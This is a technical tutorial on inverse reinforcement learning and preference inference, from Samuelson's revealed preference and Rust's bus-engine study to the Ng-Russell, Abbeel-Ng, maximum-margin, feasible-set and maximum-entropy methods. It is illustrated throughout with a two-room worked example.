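# Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and preference inference

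## Reward, policy and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and an algorithm searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a foraging bee, a maintenance manager or a computer program. Preference inference is a broader term for the same kind of reasoning from other evidence, including purchases, rankings, judgements about which of two things is better, and the words people use when they argue publicly for their aims.

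Researchers infer rewards partly because good ones are hard to write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might award +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring traffic and −1 for each action that widens the difference. But the car must also leave a safe gap in front and behind, and the designer must weigh each new term against the others by trial and error. Recordings of real drivers merging already exist, and a method that could recover the drivers' priorities from them would spare the designer much of this work. Other researchers study people or animals and want to know what their subjects are trying to achieve.

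### The forward problem

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function R(s,a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run through the MDP is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a state under a policy is the average return from following the policy from that state onward.

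In a simple example, an agent in one of two rooms, A or B, can stay or switch to the other room. Both actions always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| Room | Action | Reward | Next room | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | A | 0.25 |
| A | switch | −0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 2 |
| B | switch | 0 | A | 0.25 |

An agent that stays in B forever receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that stays in A forever receives nothing. If it moves to B instead, it receives −0.5 now and the 2 from B one step later, discounted by half, for a total of −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The best policy is therefore to move to B and stay there, which gives V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 2.

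The same calculation works in any MDP through the Bellman equation, which ties the best achievable value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the action value, Q(s,a), which is the return from taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. The last column of the table lists these values. For instance, staying in A earns 0 now and leaves the agent in a room worth 0.5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.25. The equation has exactly one solution, and a simple way to find it is to start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Starting from zero in both rooms, the estimates for B are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, with the error halving each time. The estimates for A are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.375. The first two are zero because, with only one or two steps left,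 the reward from reaching B would not outweigh the penalty for moving.

The best behaviour depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. With a discount factor below one third, the best agent would stay in A under the same four rewards, because the discounted rewards from B would be too small to make up for the 0.5.

Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state, writing R(s,a,s′). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over the possible next states always turns such a reward into an equivalent R(s,a). The equivalence holds only for the transition probabilities used in the average, so the distinction matters when the environment changes.

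### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, an observer can't see the reward column and must infer it from the agent's policy. The observer knows the rooms, the actions and where each action leads, and is usually assumed to know the discount factor. Skalse and Abate loosely describe the goal as finding a reward "as similar as possible" to the true one, where what counts as similar depends on the purpose.

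In practice, an observer sees demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, rather than the policy itself. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains these demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that if the agent keeps returning to a state, the share of visits on which it takes a given action converges on the policy's probability for that action as the data grows. But a perfect agent that starts in room A switches once and never returns, so its record holds only one observation about room A however long it runs.

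Comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones is a poor test of an inference, because doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Arora and Doshi prefer to compute the best policy for the inferred reward, then use the true reward to measure how much less value it achieves than the observed agent's policy. An inferred reward that led a learner to stay in A would lose 0.5 if the learner started in A and nothing if it started in B. This measure requires the true reward, so it can be used to test methods on cases with known answers but not to check an inference about a real person. Many different rewards also usually fit the same behaviour, and the measure gives the same score to all those that lead to equally good policies.

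### Three models of the agent

"Best explains" has a meaning only once the observer assumes a rule for how a reward produces a policy. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate count three as standard.

The simplest model of behaviour assumes that the agent is optimal, meaning that in every state it picks only actions with the highest action value. Seeing the agent switch in room A then shows that switching is worth at least as much as staying, but not how much more it is worth. People also make mistakes, and a single mistake would contradict the model.

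A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their optimal value times a constant β:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s,a′))

In room A the action values are 0.5 for switching and 0.25 for staying. With β = 4 the exponents are 2 and 1, and the agent switches with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%. In room B, where the gap between the action values is seven times as wide, it leaves about once in 1,100 steps. Mistakes are therefore rarer the more value they lose, which is roughly what one would hope of a model of error. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behaviour as β grows. Ramachandran and Amir built an early method on this model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

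A soft-optimal agent also chooses actions with probabilities exponential in their values, but for a different reason. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which at each step is a weight α times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. The resulting policy is often called a maximum causal entropy policy. Its action values Q(s,a) solve a Bellman equation in which a smoothed maximum, α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), replaces the ordinary one, and its choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α).

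The two noisy models are easy to confuse, but they predict different behaviour in the rooms example. With α at 0.25, so that the multiplier 1/α is again 4, the soft-optimal agent switches out of A 69% of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational agent does so 73% of the time. The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily now but values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal. The soft-optimal agent also counts the bonus it expects for future randomness. In A, the two actions are close in value and choosing randomly loses little reward, so the prospect of collecting the bonus there again makes staying slightly more attractive. The soft value of staying rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, while that of switching hardly changes. An observer who assumed the wrong model would infer slightly wrong rewards from the same frequencies.

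Skalse and Abate defend soft optimality as a model of agents with limited minds. A traveller may choose a slow direct train over a faster route with several connections, because the faster route is only faster if nothing goes wrong. The bonus for randomness captures some of this preference for plans that still work after a mistake. Neither formula is a theory of human psychology, though, and both assume that the agent is right on average about which action is better.

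### Origins

The idea that choices reveal preferences is older than the MDP. Paul Samuelson introduced what economists now call revealed preference in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that the shopper never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat gave the exact condition under which some utility function accounts for a finite list of purchases. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory, that the approach was originally meant to rid economics of mental states such as preference and utility, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour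 to infer them.

Engineers reached the question from control theory, where a controller is a policy and a cost takes the place of a reward. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a given control law and asked for every performance index under which it would be optimal. He solved the problem for systems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and one control variable. Much of the later work on the subject has had to return to the problem of finding the whole set of answers.

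Economists then extended the inference to decisions made over time. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. Replacing an engine cost roughly $8,000 on average, while waiting risked a breakdown on the road. Rust had ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses but no figure for what Zurcher thought a breakdown cost in lost customer goodwill, so he inferred Zurcher's costs from the replacement decisions by maximum likelihood. In a footnote he called this the "inverse" of the usual engineering exercise, which starts from the costs and derives the replacement rule.

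Machine learning researchers took up the problem under its present name a decade later. Stuart Russell posed it in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and suggested it as a way to model human and animal behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Economists and computer scientists worked largely separately, but Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two groups arrived at much the same equations. These include the exponential choice rule, which economists derive by assuming that the agent sees things the observer does not.

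### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Imitation learning is a more direct way to build a machine that drives like a good driver. In its simplest form, it fits a function from states to actions without using rewards. It needs no behavioural model and no assumption that the demonstrator is rational. Inferring a reward is harder, so the case for doing it depends on what the reward adds.

The main reason to infer a reward rather than copy a policy is transfer, which means using a reward inferred in one environment to choose actions in another. Suppose the door between the rooms begins to stick and opens on only one attempt in four, while each attempt from A still gives a reward of −0.5. A learner that copied the old policy keeps pushing at the door, and the value of that policy from A is now −0.4. A learner that has the four rewards can solve the Bellman equation again and find that it should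 stay put, which has a value of 0. Economists call this point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules gives misleading predictions under the new policy. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been so high for so long that past data gave little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated drivers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax policies. In their model, lowering taxes on new cars and raising the fuel tax left most Danes better off, increased tax revenue and reduced emissions.

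The other usual argument for inferring a reward is that it is shorter to describe than a policy. In chess the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while a policy must cover every position on the board. The claim that the reward is the most succinct description of a task is a presupposition, and lecturers at McGill University (2024) teach it as one. It does not always hold, since in the two rooms the policy is shorter. A reward can also be long, and Google used 360 million parameters to represent the route preferences it inferred from 110 million trips on its maps, although Rawat and Rust report that the recommendations built on them improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

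A learner that recovers the reward can also do better than its teacher. The Boltzmann-rational agent above stays in A on 27% of its turns, so from a start in A its policy, and any faithful copy of it, is worth 0.42. A learner that recovers the reward and then optimises it gets the full 0.5, because it treats staying in A as an error rather than part of the goal. This works only if the behavioural model correctly separates error from intention.

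How much of the true reward must be recovered depends on the purpose. Arora and Doshi describe a project that inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. Such work doesn't require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Someone who wants to know what the pilot cares about, or how the pilot would fly a different aircraft, does need the true reward.

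## Rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal

If we assume that an agent is optimal, each of its choices constrains its reward, which must make the chosen action at least as good as every alternative. Economists worked out such constraints for shoppers, whose choices are simpler than those in a Markov decision process because buying one basket of goods does not change what is on sale the next day.

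### Consistent purchases

Suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 5 on one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper spends 5 on two apples and one pear. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 4 on Monday, leaving money for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, Monday's purchase shows a strict preference for Monday's basket. Monday's basket would also have cost only 4 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's purchase shows the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases.

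The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids contradictions of this kind among any number of purchases. A purchase reveals a strict preference for the chosen basket over every basket that cost less at the time, and a weak preference over any that cost the same. GARP holds if no chain of these preferences returns to its starting point with a strict preference along the way. It allows a loop of only weak preferences, since the shopper may be indifferent between the baskets. Afriat's theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a continuous and increasing utility function can explain the purchases if and only if GARP holds.

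The surprising half of the theorem is that the absence of loops is enough. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, give two short proofs for a finite list of prices and purchases. The usual construction looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

where xₜ is the basket and pₜ the prices. The utility of any other basket x is then the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can check them quickly.

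More than one utility function can fit purchases that pass the test. Suppose the shopper had instead bought two apples and a pear on Monday, and an apple and two pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost 4, and the shopper could not have afforded either one on the other day. For a apples and p pears, the utility functions a × p and min(a + 2p, 2a + p) both fit these purchases. The first ranks a basket of four apples below two apples and a pear, while the second ranks the two baskets equally.

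Without the assumption that more is better, a utility function that gave every basket the same value would explain any purchases, including contradictory ones. There is usually no such natural assumption for sequential choice.

### The condition for sequential choice

Ng and Russell derived the corresponding condition for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, so the vector R has one reward per state. P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a is the matrix when it takes action a in every state. The value of the policy satisfies V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so each row gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state.

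Now compare following the policy with taking action a once and following the policy afterwards. The agent collects the same reward in its current state either way, so the policy is at least as good whenever it leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average. That means P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because if no single departure from the policy helps in any state, V solves the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the best achievable value. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the compatible rewards form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, if the observer also sets a lowest and a highest possible reward.

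In the two rooms, where the agent moves to B and stays there, a reward that depends only on the room gives V(B) = 2R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + R(B). In either room, the agent's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so its behaviour is optimal exactly when V(B) ≥ V(A), which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Any discount factor gives the same inequality. A reward of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfies it, as does 99 in A and 100 in B. Equal rewards in both rooms also satisfy it, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

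If the agent instead moved back and forth between A and B, only constant rewards would make its behaviour optimal, because its choice in A would require V(B) ≥ V(A) and its choice in B would require V(A) ≥ V(B). If the reward can also depend on the action, then a reward of 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other action makes even this behaviour optimal. With such rewards, no deterministic policy in a single environment can refute the assumption that the agent is optimal, whereas two purchases can refute the corresponding assumption about a consumer.

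### Choosing one reward with a linear programme

To choose among the compatible rewards, Ng and Russell looked for one that makes the agent's actions much better than the alternatives while keeping the rewards themselves small or zero. In the form given by Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, the task is to maximise

Σₛ minₐ [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

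subject to the optimality condition and a limit R_max on the size of each reward. The minimum runs over the actions that the agent did not choose. The first sum is the margin, which measures how much worse the next state would be on average if the agent took its best alternative. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for size. Doubling every reward would double the margin, so the problem needs the limit to have a solution, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. After a standard rewriting, the objective and constraints are all linear, and ordinary software can find the best solution.

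In the two rooms, with R_max at 1, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in each room, so the objective is 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). For any λ below 2, the solution is −1 for A and 1 for B, or 0 for A and 1 for B if the observer also rules out negative rewards. For any λ above 2, the solution is zero for both rooms, and every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold above which the solution is zero, and they recommend a λ just below it.

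These answers differ, even though the agent's behaviour is the same, because they depend on the observer's choice of λ and the limits. The behaviour implies only that R(B) ≥ R(A). The margin and the penalty are used to choose among rewards that already fit the behaviour, so more demonstrations of the same policy would not correct a bad choice. Favouring a wide margin means guessing that the agent's decisions were not close, but under the original rewards in the two rooms, the decision to leave A was fairly close.

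The programme's guess can still be close to the true reward. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional, and its best policy chose the right action in 94% of the cells. The programme does worse with an agent that pursues several goals in turn, because the goals conflict and the inferred reward is likely to be zero everywhere. For such agents, Zhu and colleagues split the record wherever the goal changes and infer a separate reward for each part.

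### Matching an expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance rather than find the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state. For a driver, the features might be which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. A policy's feature counts, μ(π), are the discounted sums of the features along a run, averaged over runs. The value of the policy is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature counts are equally good whatever the weights.

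The algorithm uses this fact as follows.

1. Estimate the expert's feature counts, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add its feature counts to the collection and return to step 3.

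Step 3 requires a quadratic programme. A simpler version keeps a running point, which starts at the first policy's feature counts. The weights are μ_E minus this point. After each new policy, the point moves as close to μ_E as it can on the line joining its old position to the new policy's feature counts.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies it has found has feature counts within ε of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The linear programming method in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) can turn the mixture into a single policy with the same expected reward. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the mixture's value differs from the expert's by at most ε. This also limits how much better than the expert the learner can do, so a learner that matches a mediocre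 expert's counts will perform about as well as that expert.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 on a value scale from −10 to 10, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. In their tests on a 128 × 128 grid, however, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance, while direct copying needed many more.

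The two-room example shows why matching the counts does not recover the weights. Each room has one feature, and the agent starts in A. The expert spends one step in A and the rest in B, so its discounted counts are 1 for A and 1 for B. A first policy that stays in A has counts of 2 and 0. The simpler version of the algorithm takes the difference as its weights, −1 for A and 1 for B, and the best policy for those weights matches the expert's counts exactly. The algorithm then stops, and it would have stopped with the same weights if the true rewards for A and B had been 0 and 1, or 0.2 and 0.3.

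Abbeel and Ng then tried the method in a simulated car that travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than all other traffic. The car could take any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. One style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, another hit as many cars as possible, and another kept to the middle lane regardless of traffic. After 30 rounds of the algorithm for each style, they chose a policy by inspection, and in every case it reproduced the style. In the collision-seeking style, for example, the demonstrator's collision count was 0.117 and the learned policy's was 0.133. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence is the similar counts and the experimenters' judgement of the driving.

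The weights mostly looked sensible. The weight on collisions, for example, was −0.08 for the careful driver and 0.23 for the aggressive one. But for the driver who never left the middle lane, the weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The demonstration could not support that difference because the driver never entered either lane, and the description of the driving style gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

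### Allowing for imperfect demonstrations

Maximum margin planning also looks for weights on features, but it returns one set of weights and does not require any demonstration to be exactly optimal. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, designed it for outdoor robots that plan routes across a map. Engineers could easily draw the route they wanted, but they struggled to set the costs of slopes, vegetation and other terrain that would make a planner choose it. Each training example is a map with a desired route, and the weights must satisfy

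w·f(example) + ζ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every alternative route y

where f adds up the features along a route. The loss L(y) measures how far y departs from the example, for instance by counting the places it visits that the example does not. A near miss therefore need only score slightly worse than the example, while a very different route must score much worse. The slack ζ is the amount by which the example falls short of this standard. The method minimises the squared length of w plus a penalty on the slack, so a poor demonstration costs something but no longer makes the problem insoluble.

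Training repeatedly plans the best route under the current reward plus the loss, then raises the weights of features more common on the demonstrated route and lowers those of features more common on the planned one. The planning step can use any fast route-finding program, which made the method practical on large maps. Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner separately on a route that followed roads and on one that seemed chosen to stay hidden, and the routes it planned on a part of the map not used in training differed in the same way.

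The solution is unique partly because the method penalises large weights and the designer has chosen a loss, so the method still needs tie-breakers even with slack. Slack also treats a mistake as a shortfall to minimise, without modelling which mistakes the demonstrator was likely to make.

### Keeping the whole set

More recent work often estimates the entire set of compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set, and leaves the choice among them for later. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) credit this approach to Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and extend it to fixed datasets, where the learner cannot try more actions. If the rewards in the two rooms depend only on the room and lie between 0 and 1, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first number is the reward in A.

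Rewards compatible with the observed behaviour can make different behaviour optimal in a new environment, so a learner that has to act there must choose. Moving to B is optimal under a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, and also under the original rewards, which include a penalty of 0.5 for each attempt to leave A. If the door sticks three times out of four, pushing is still optimal under the first reward, but staying in A is optimal under the original ones. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, therefore treat the choice of policy for a new environment as a problem that needs its own criterion. They use the centroid, or average, of the feasible set, which for the triangle is a reward of 1/3 in A and 2/3 in B.

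Feasible sets can also accommodate imperfect demonstrators. Poiani and colleagues showed that adding suboptimal demonstrators shrinks the set, provided that one demonstrator is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. The observer specifies an upper limit on how much value each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, and the method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

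For example, suppose that the rewards in two rooms, A and B, are non-negative and add up to 1. If a perfect demonstrator starts in A and moves to B at once, R(B) must be at least 0.5. Another demonstrator stays in A for one extra step on a fifth of the runs. If the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, this delay lowers its average return by 0.1. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator's average return is at most 0.1 below optimal can conclude that R(B) is at least 0.44, which is nearly as informative.

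Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the declared limits are small, the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under every reward in the set. The same can hold when all the demonstrators are poor, as long as they are varied enough that, under each badly wrong reward, at least one of them exceeds its limit. On data sets constructed for the comparison, two standard methods, one based on likelihood and one on rankings, had a fixed error, while the error of the feasible set could be made as small as desired.

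These results depend on limits that somebody has to supply. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. Even with accurate limits, the set contains a reward that is the same everywhere, so Kim and colleagues add rules for choosing a useful reward from the set.

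## Estimating a reward by likelihood

A noisy behavioural model removes the need to specify in advance how far each demonstrator falls short, because it gives every action a probability, including mistakes. Each candidate reward then predicts how often the agent will take each action, and an observer can compare the predictions with the record. The usual score is the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions if the reward R were the true one:

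L(R) = π_R(a₁|s₁) × π_R(a₂|s₂) × … × π_R(a_T|s_T)

Here π_R is the policy that the behavioural model derives from R. The probabilities of moving from state to state also affect the record, but they are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel when the observer compares two.

Suppose an observer sees the Boltzmann-rational agent, with β = 4, make ten choices in room A and switch eight times. Candidate 1 is the original reward, with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving A, and it predicts switching 73% of the time. Candidate 2 has a penalty of 1, which makes staying and switching equally good, so it predicts switching 50% of the time. The likelihood of the observed choices is 0.73⁸ × 0.27² ≈ 0.0059 under candidate 1 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under candidate 2, a ratio of about 6 to 1. An observer who began with even odds should now give candidate 1 a probability of 86%, and one who began at 9 to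 1 against it should give it 40%.

The agent's mistakes make this inference possible. A perfect agent would leave A at once under any penalty below 1, so its behaviour could not show whether the penalty was 0.1 or 0.9. A noisy agent leaves less reliably as the penalty grows. If everything but the penalty is known, a penalty of 0.31 makes the record most likely, and under it the agent would switch exactly 80% of the time. Its likelihood is only 14% higher than candidate 1's, so an estimate from ten choices could be well off. The estimate also depends on β. With β = 8, the same ten choices would give a penalty of 0.65.

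### Harold Zurcher's engines

Finding the best reward may require computing π_R hundreds of times, and each computation means solving an MDP. Rust worked out a practical procedure for his study of Harold Zurcher, the bus maintenance manager in Madison. The state was a bus's mileage since its last engine replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it. Rust had to estimate the cost of a replacement and the rate at which monthly operating costs, including lost customer goodwill, rose with mileage.

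An optimal agent in this model would replace every engine on reaching the same mileage, but Zurcher's replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things that the records did not contain, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays. He therefore added a random shock to the reward of each option each month, which Zurcher could see and the observer could not. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the chance of replacing an engine at mileage x is

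P(replace | x) = exp(Q(x, replace)) / [exp(Q(x, keep)) + exp(Q(x, replace))]

The action values Q solve the same smoothed Bellman equation as those of a soft-optimal agent with α = 1. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models.

The nested fixed-point algorithm estimates the unknowns with one loop inside another.

1. Choose trial values for the replacement cost and the rate of increase.
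2. In the inner loop, solve the smoothed Bellman equation for those values, which gives the chance of replacement at each mileage.
3. Compute the likelihood of all the recorded decisions.
4. In the outer loop, move the trial values in the direction that raises the likelihood, and repeat until it stops rising.

Rust used the odometer readings to estimate the monthly mileage probabilities separately. The inner loop took about a minute on an IBM personal computer, and each evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes.

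The records covered 8,156 monthly decisions. Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the buses bought in 1975, even though a replacement cost $9,499 on the newer buses and $7,513 on the older ones. The estimates explain this by operating costs that rose about twice as fast with mileage on the newer buses. The estimated replacement cost was 11.7 for the newer buses and 10.1 for the older ones, and the estimated increase in monthly operating costs per 5,000 miles was 0.0048 and 0.0023. These units are arbitrary, because choices alone do not determine the size of the shocks, but they can be converted to dollars using the known replacement costs. Every 5,000 miles added about $3.90 a month to the cost of running a newer bus and $1.70 to that of an older one. The $3.90 figure is rough, because the standard error for the newer buses was more than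 a third of the estimate.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher planned ahead by comparing a discount factor of 0.9999 with one of 0. An agent with a discount factor of 0 replaces an engine only when that saves money in the same month. Such an agent would make Zurcher's decisions only if operating costs rose so steeply that a newer bus with 200,000 miles on its engine cost about $5,000 a month more to run than one with a new engine. The far-sighted model fitted better, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in the data processing and obtained essentially the same p-values.

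These tests assume that costs rise in a straight line. With a cubic cost curve, the log-likelihoods for the newer buses were −131.1 for the far-sighted model and −131.2 for the short-sighted one. When Rust allowed a curve of any shape, the two models fitted exactly equally well. The statistical evidence that Zurcher planned ahead therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve as much as from his decisions.

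### Reading values from choice frequencies

In 1993 the economists Hotz and Miller found a way to skip the inner loop, and Rawat and Rust describe their method in a survey. Under the exponential choice rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values, divided by α. If a soft-optimal agent with α = 0.25 switches out of room A 69% of the time, the logarithm of 69/31 is 0.8, so switching is worth about 0.2 more than staying. The observer can calculate this without solving a Bellman equation.

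The method first estimates the policy from the observed frequencies. That policy determines how often the agent will visit each state in future and how much the unseen shocks will add to its rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer solves one linear system for each feature and one more for the shocks. The value of each action is then a sum with known coefficients and unknown weights, so finding the weights is little harder than an ordinary logistic regression.

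This saves computation but adds noise, because the frequencies are unreliable wherever data are scarce. Zurcher's records for these buses contain 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage intervals, so at least 30 intervals have none. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the observer has to smooth the frequencies first. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced the problem by using the estimated weights to compute new choice probabilities and repeating the procedure. If the estimates converge, they match those from maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested algorithm, usually with less computation.

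### Maximum entropy

Machine learning researchers arrived at exponential choice while trying to match an expert's feature counts. Many policies can have the same counts, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gave no reason to prefer one over another. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the most random behaviour that still matches the counts, because anything less random would imply a preference that the demonstrations don't support.

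Suppose first that actions have certain outcomes. Let f_ζ be the total of each feature along a path ζ, and f̃ the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The task is to choose path probabilities P(ζ) that maximise the entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and to the probabilities adding up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier θₖ to the constraint on each feature and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives log P(ζ) = θ·f_ζ + constant, or

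P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths.

The multipliers are reward weights. Paths with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

To find the weights, the method maximises the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model expects, so the gradient is

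f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

or the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If real drivers make two left turns per trip and the model expects three, the gradient for left turns is −1, and the next step makes left turns more costly. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best fit. There the observed and expected counts are equal, so the model matches the expert's performance just as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

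A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each state. These sums give the probability of each action. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each state. It repeats both passes each time the weights change.

The maximum entropy model gives different probabilities from Boltzmann-rational choice. Suppose a road forks. One branch leads straight to the destination and the other forks again, so there are three equally good routes. A Boltzmann-rational driver picks each branch half the time, and so takes the direct route 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. If drivers chose evenly among the three routes, an observer who used the Boltzmann model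 would conclude that they disliked the direct one.

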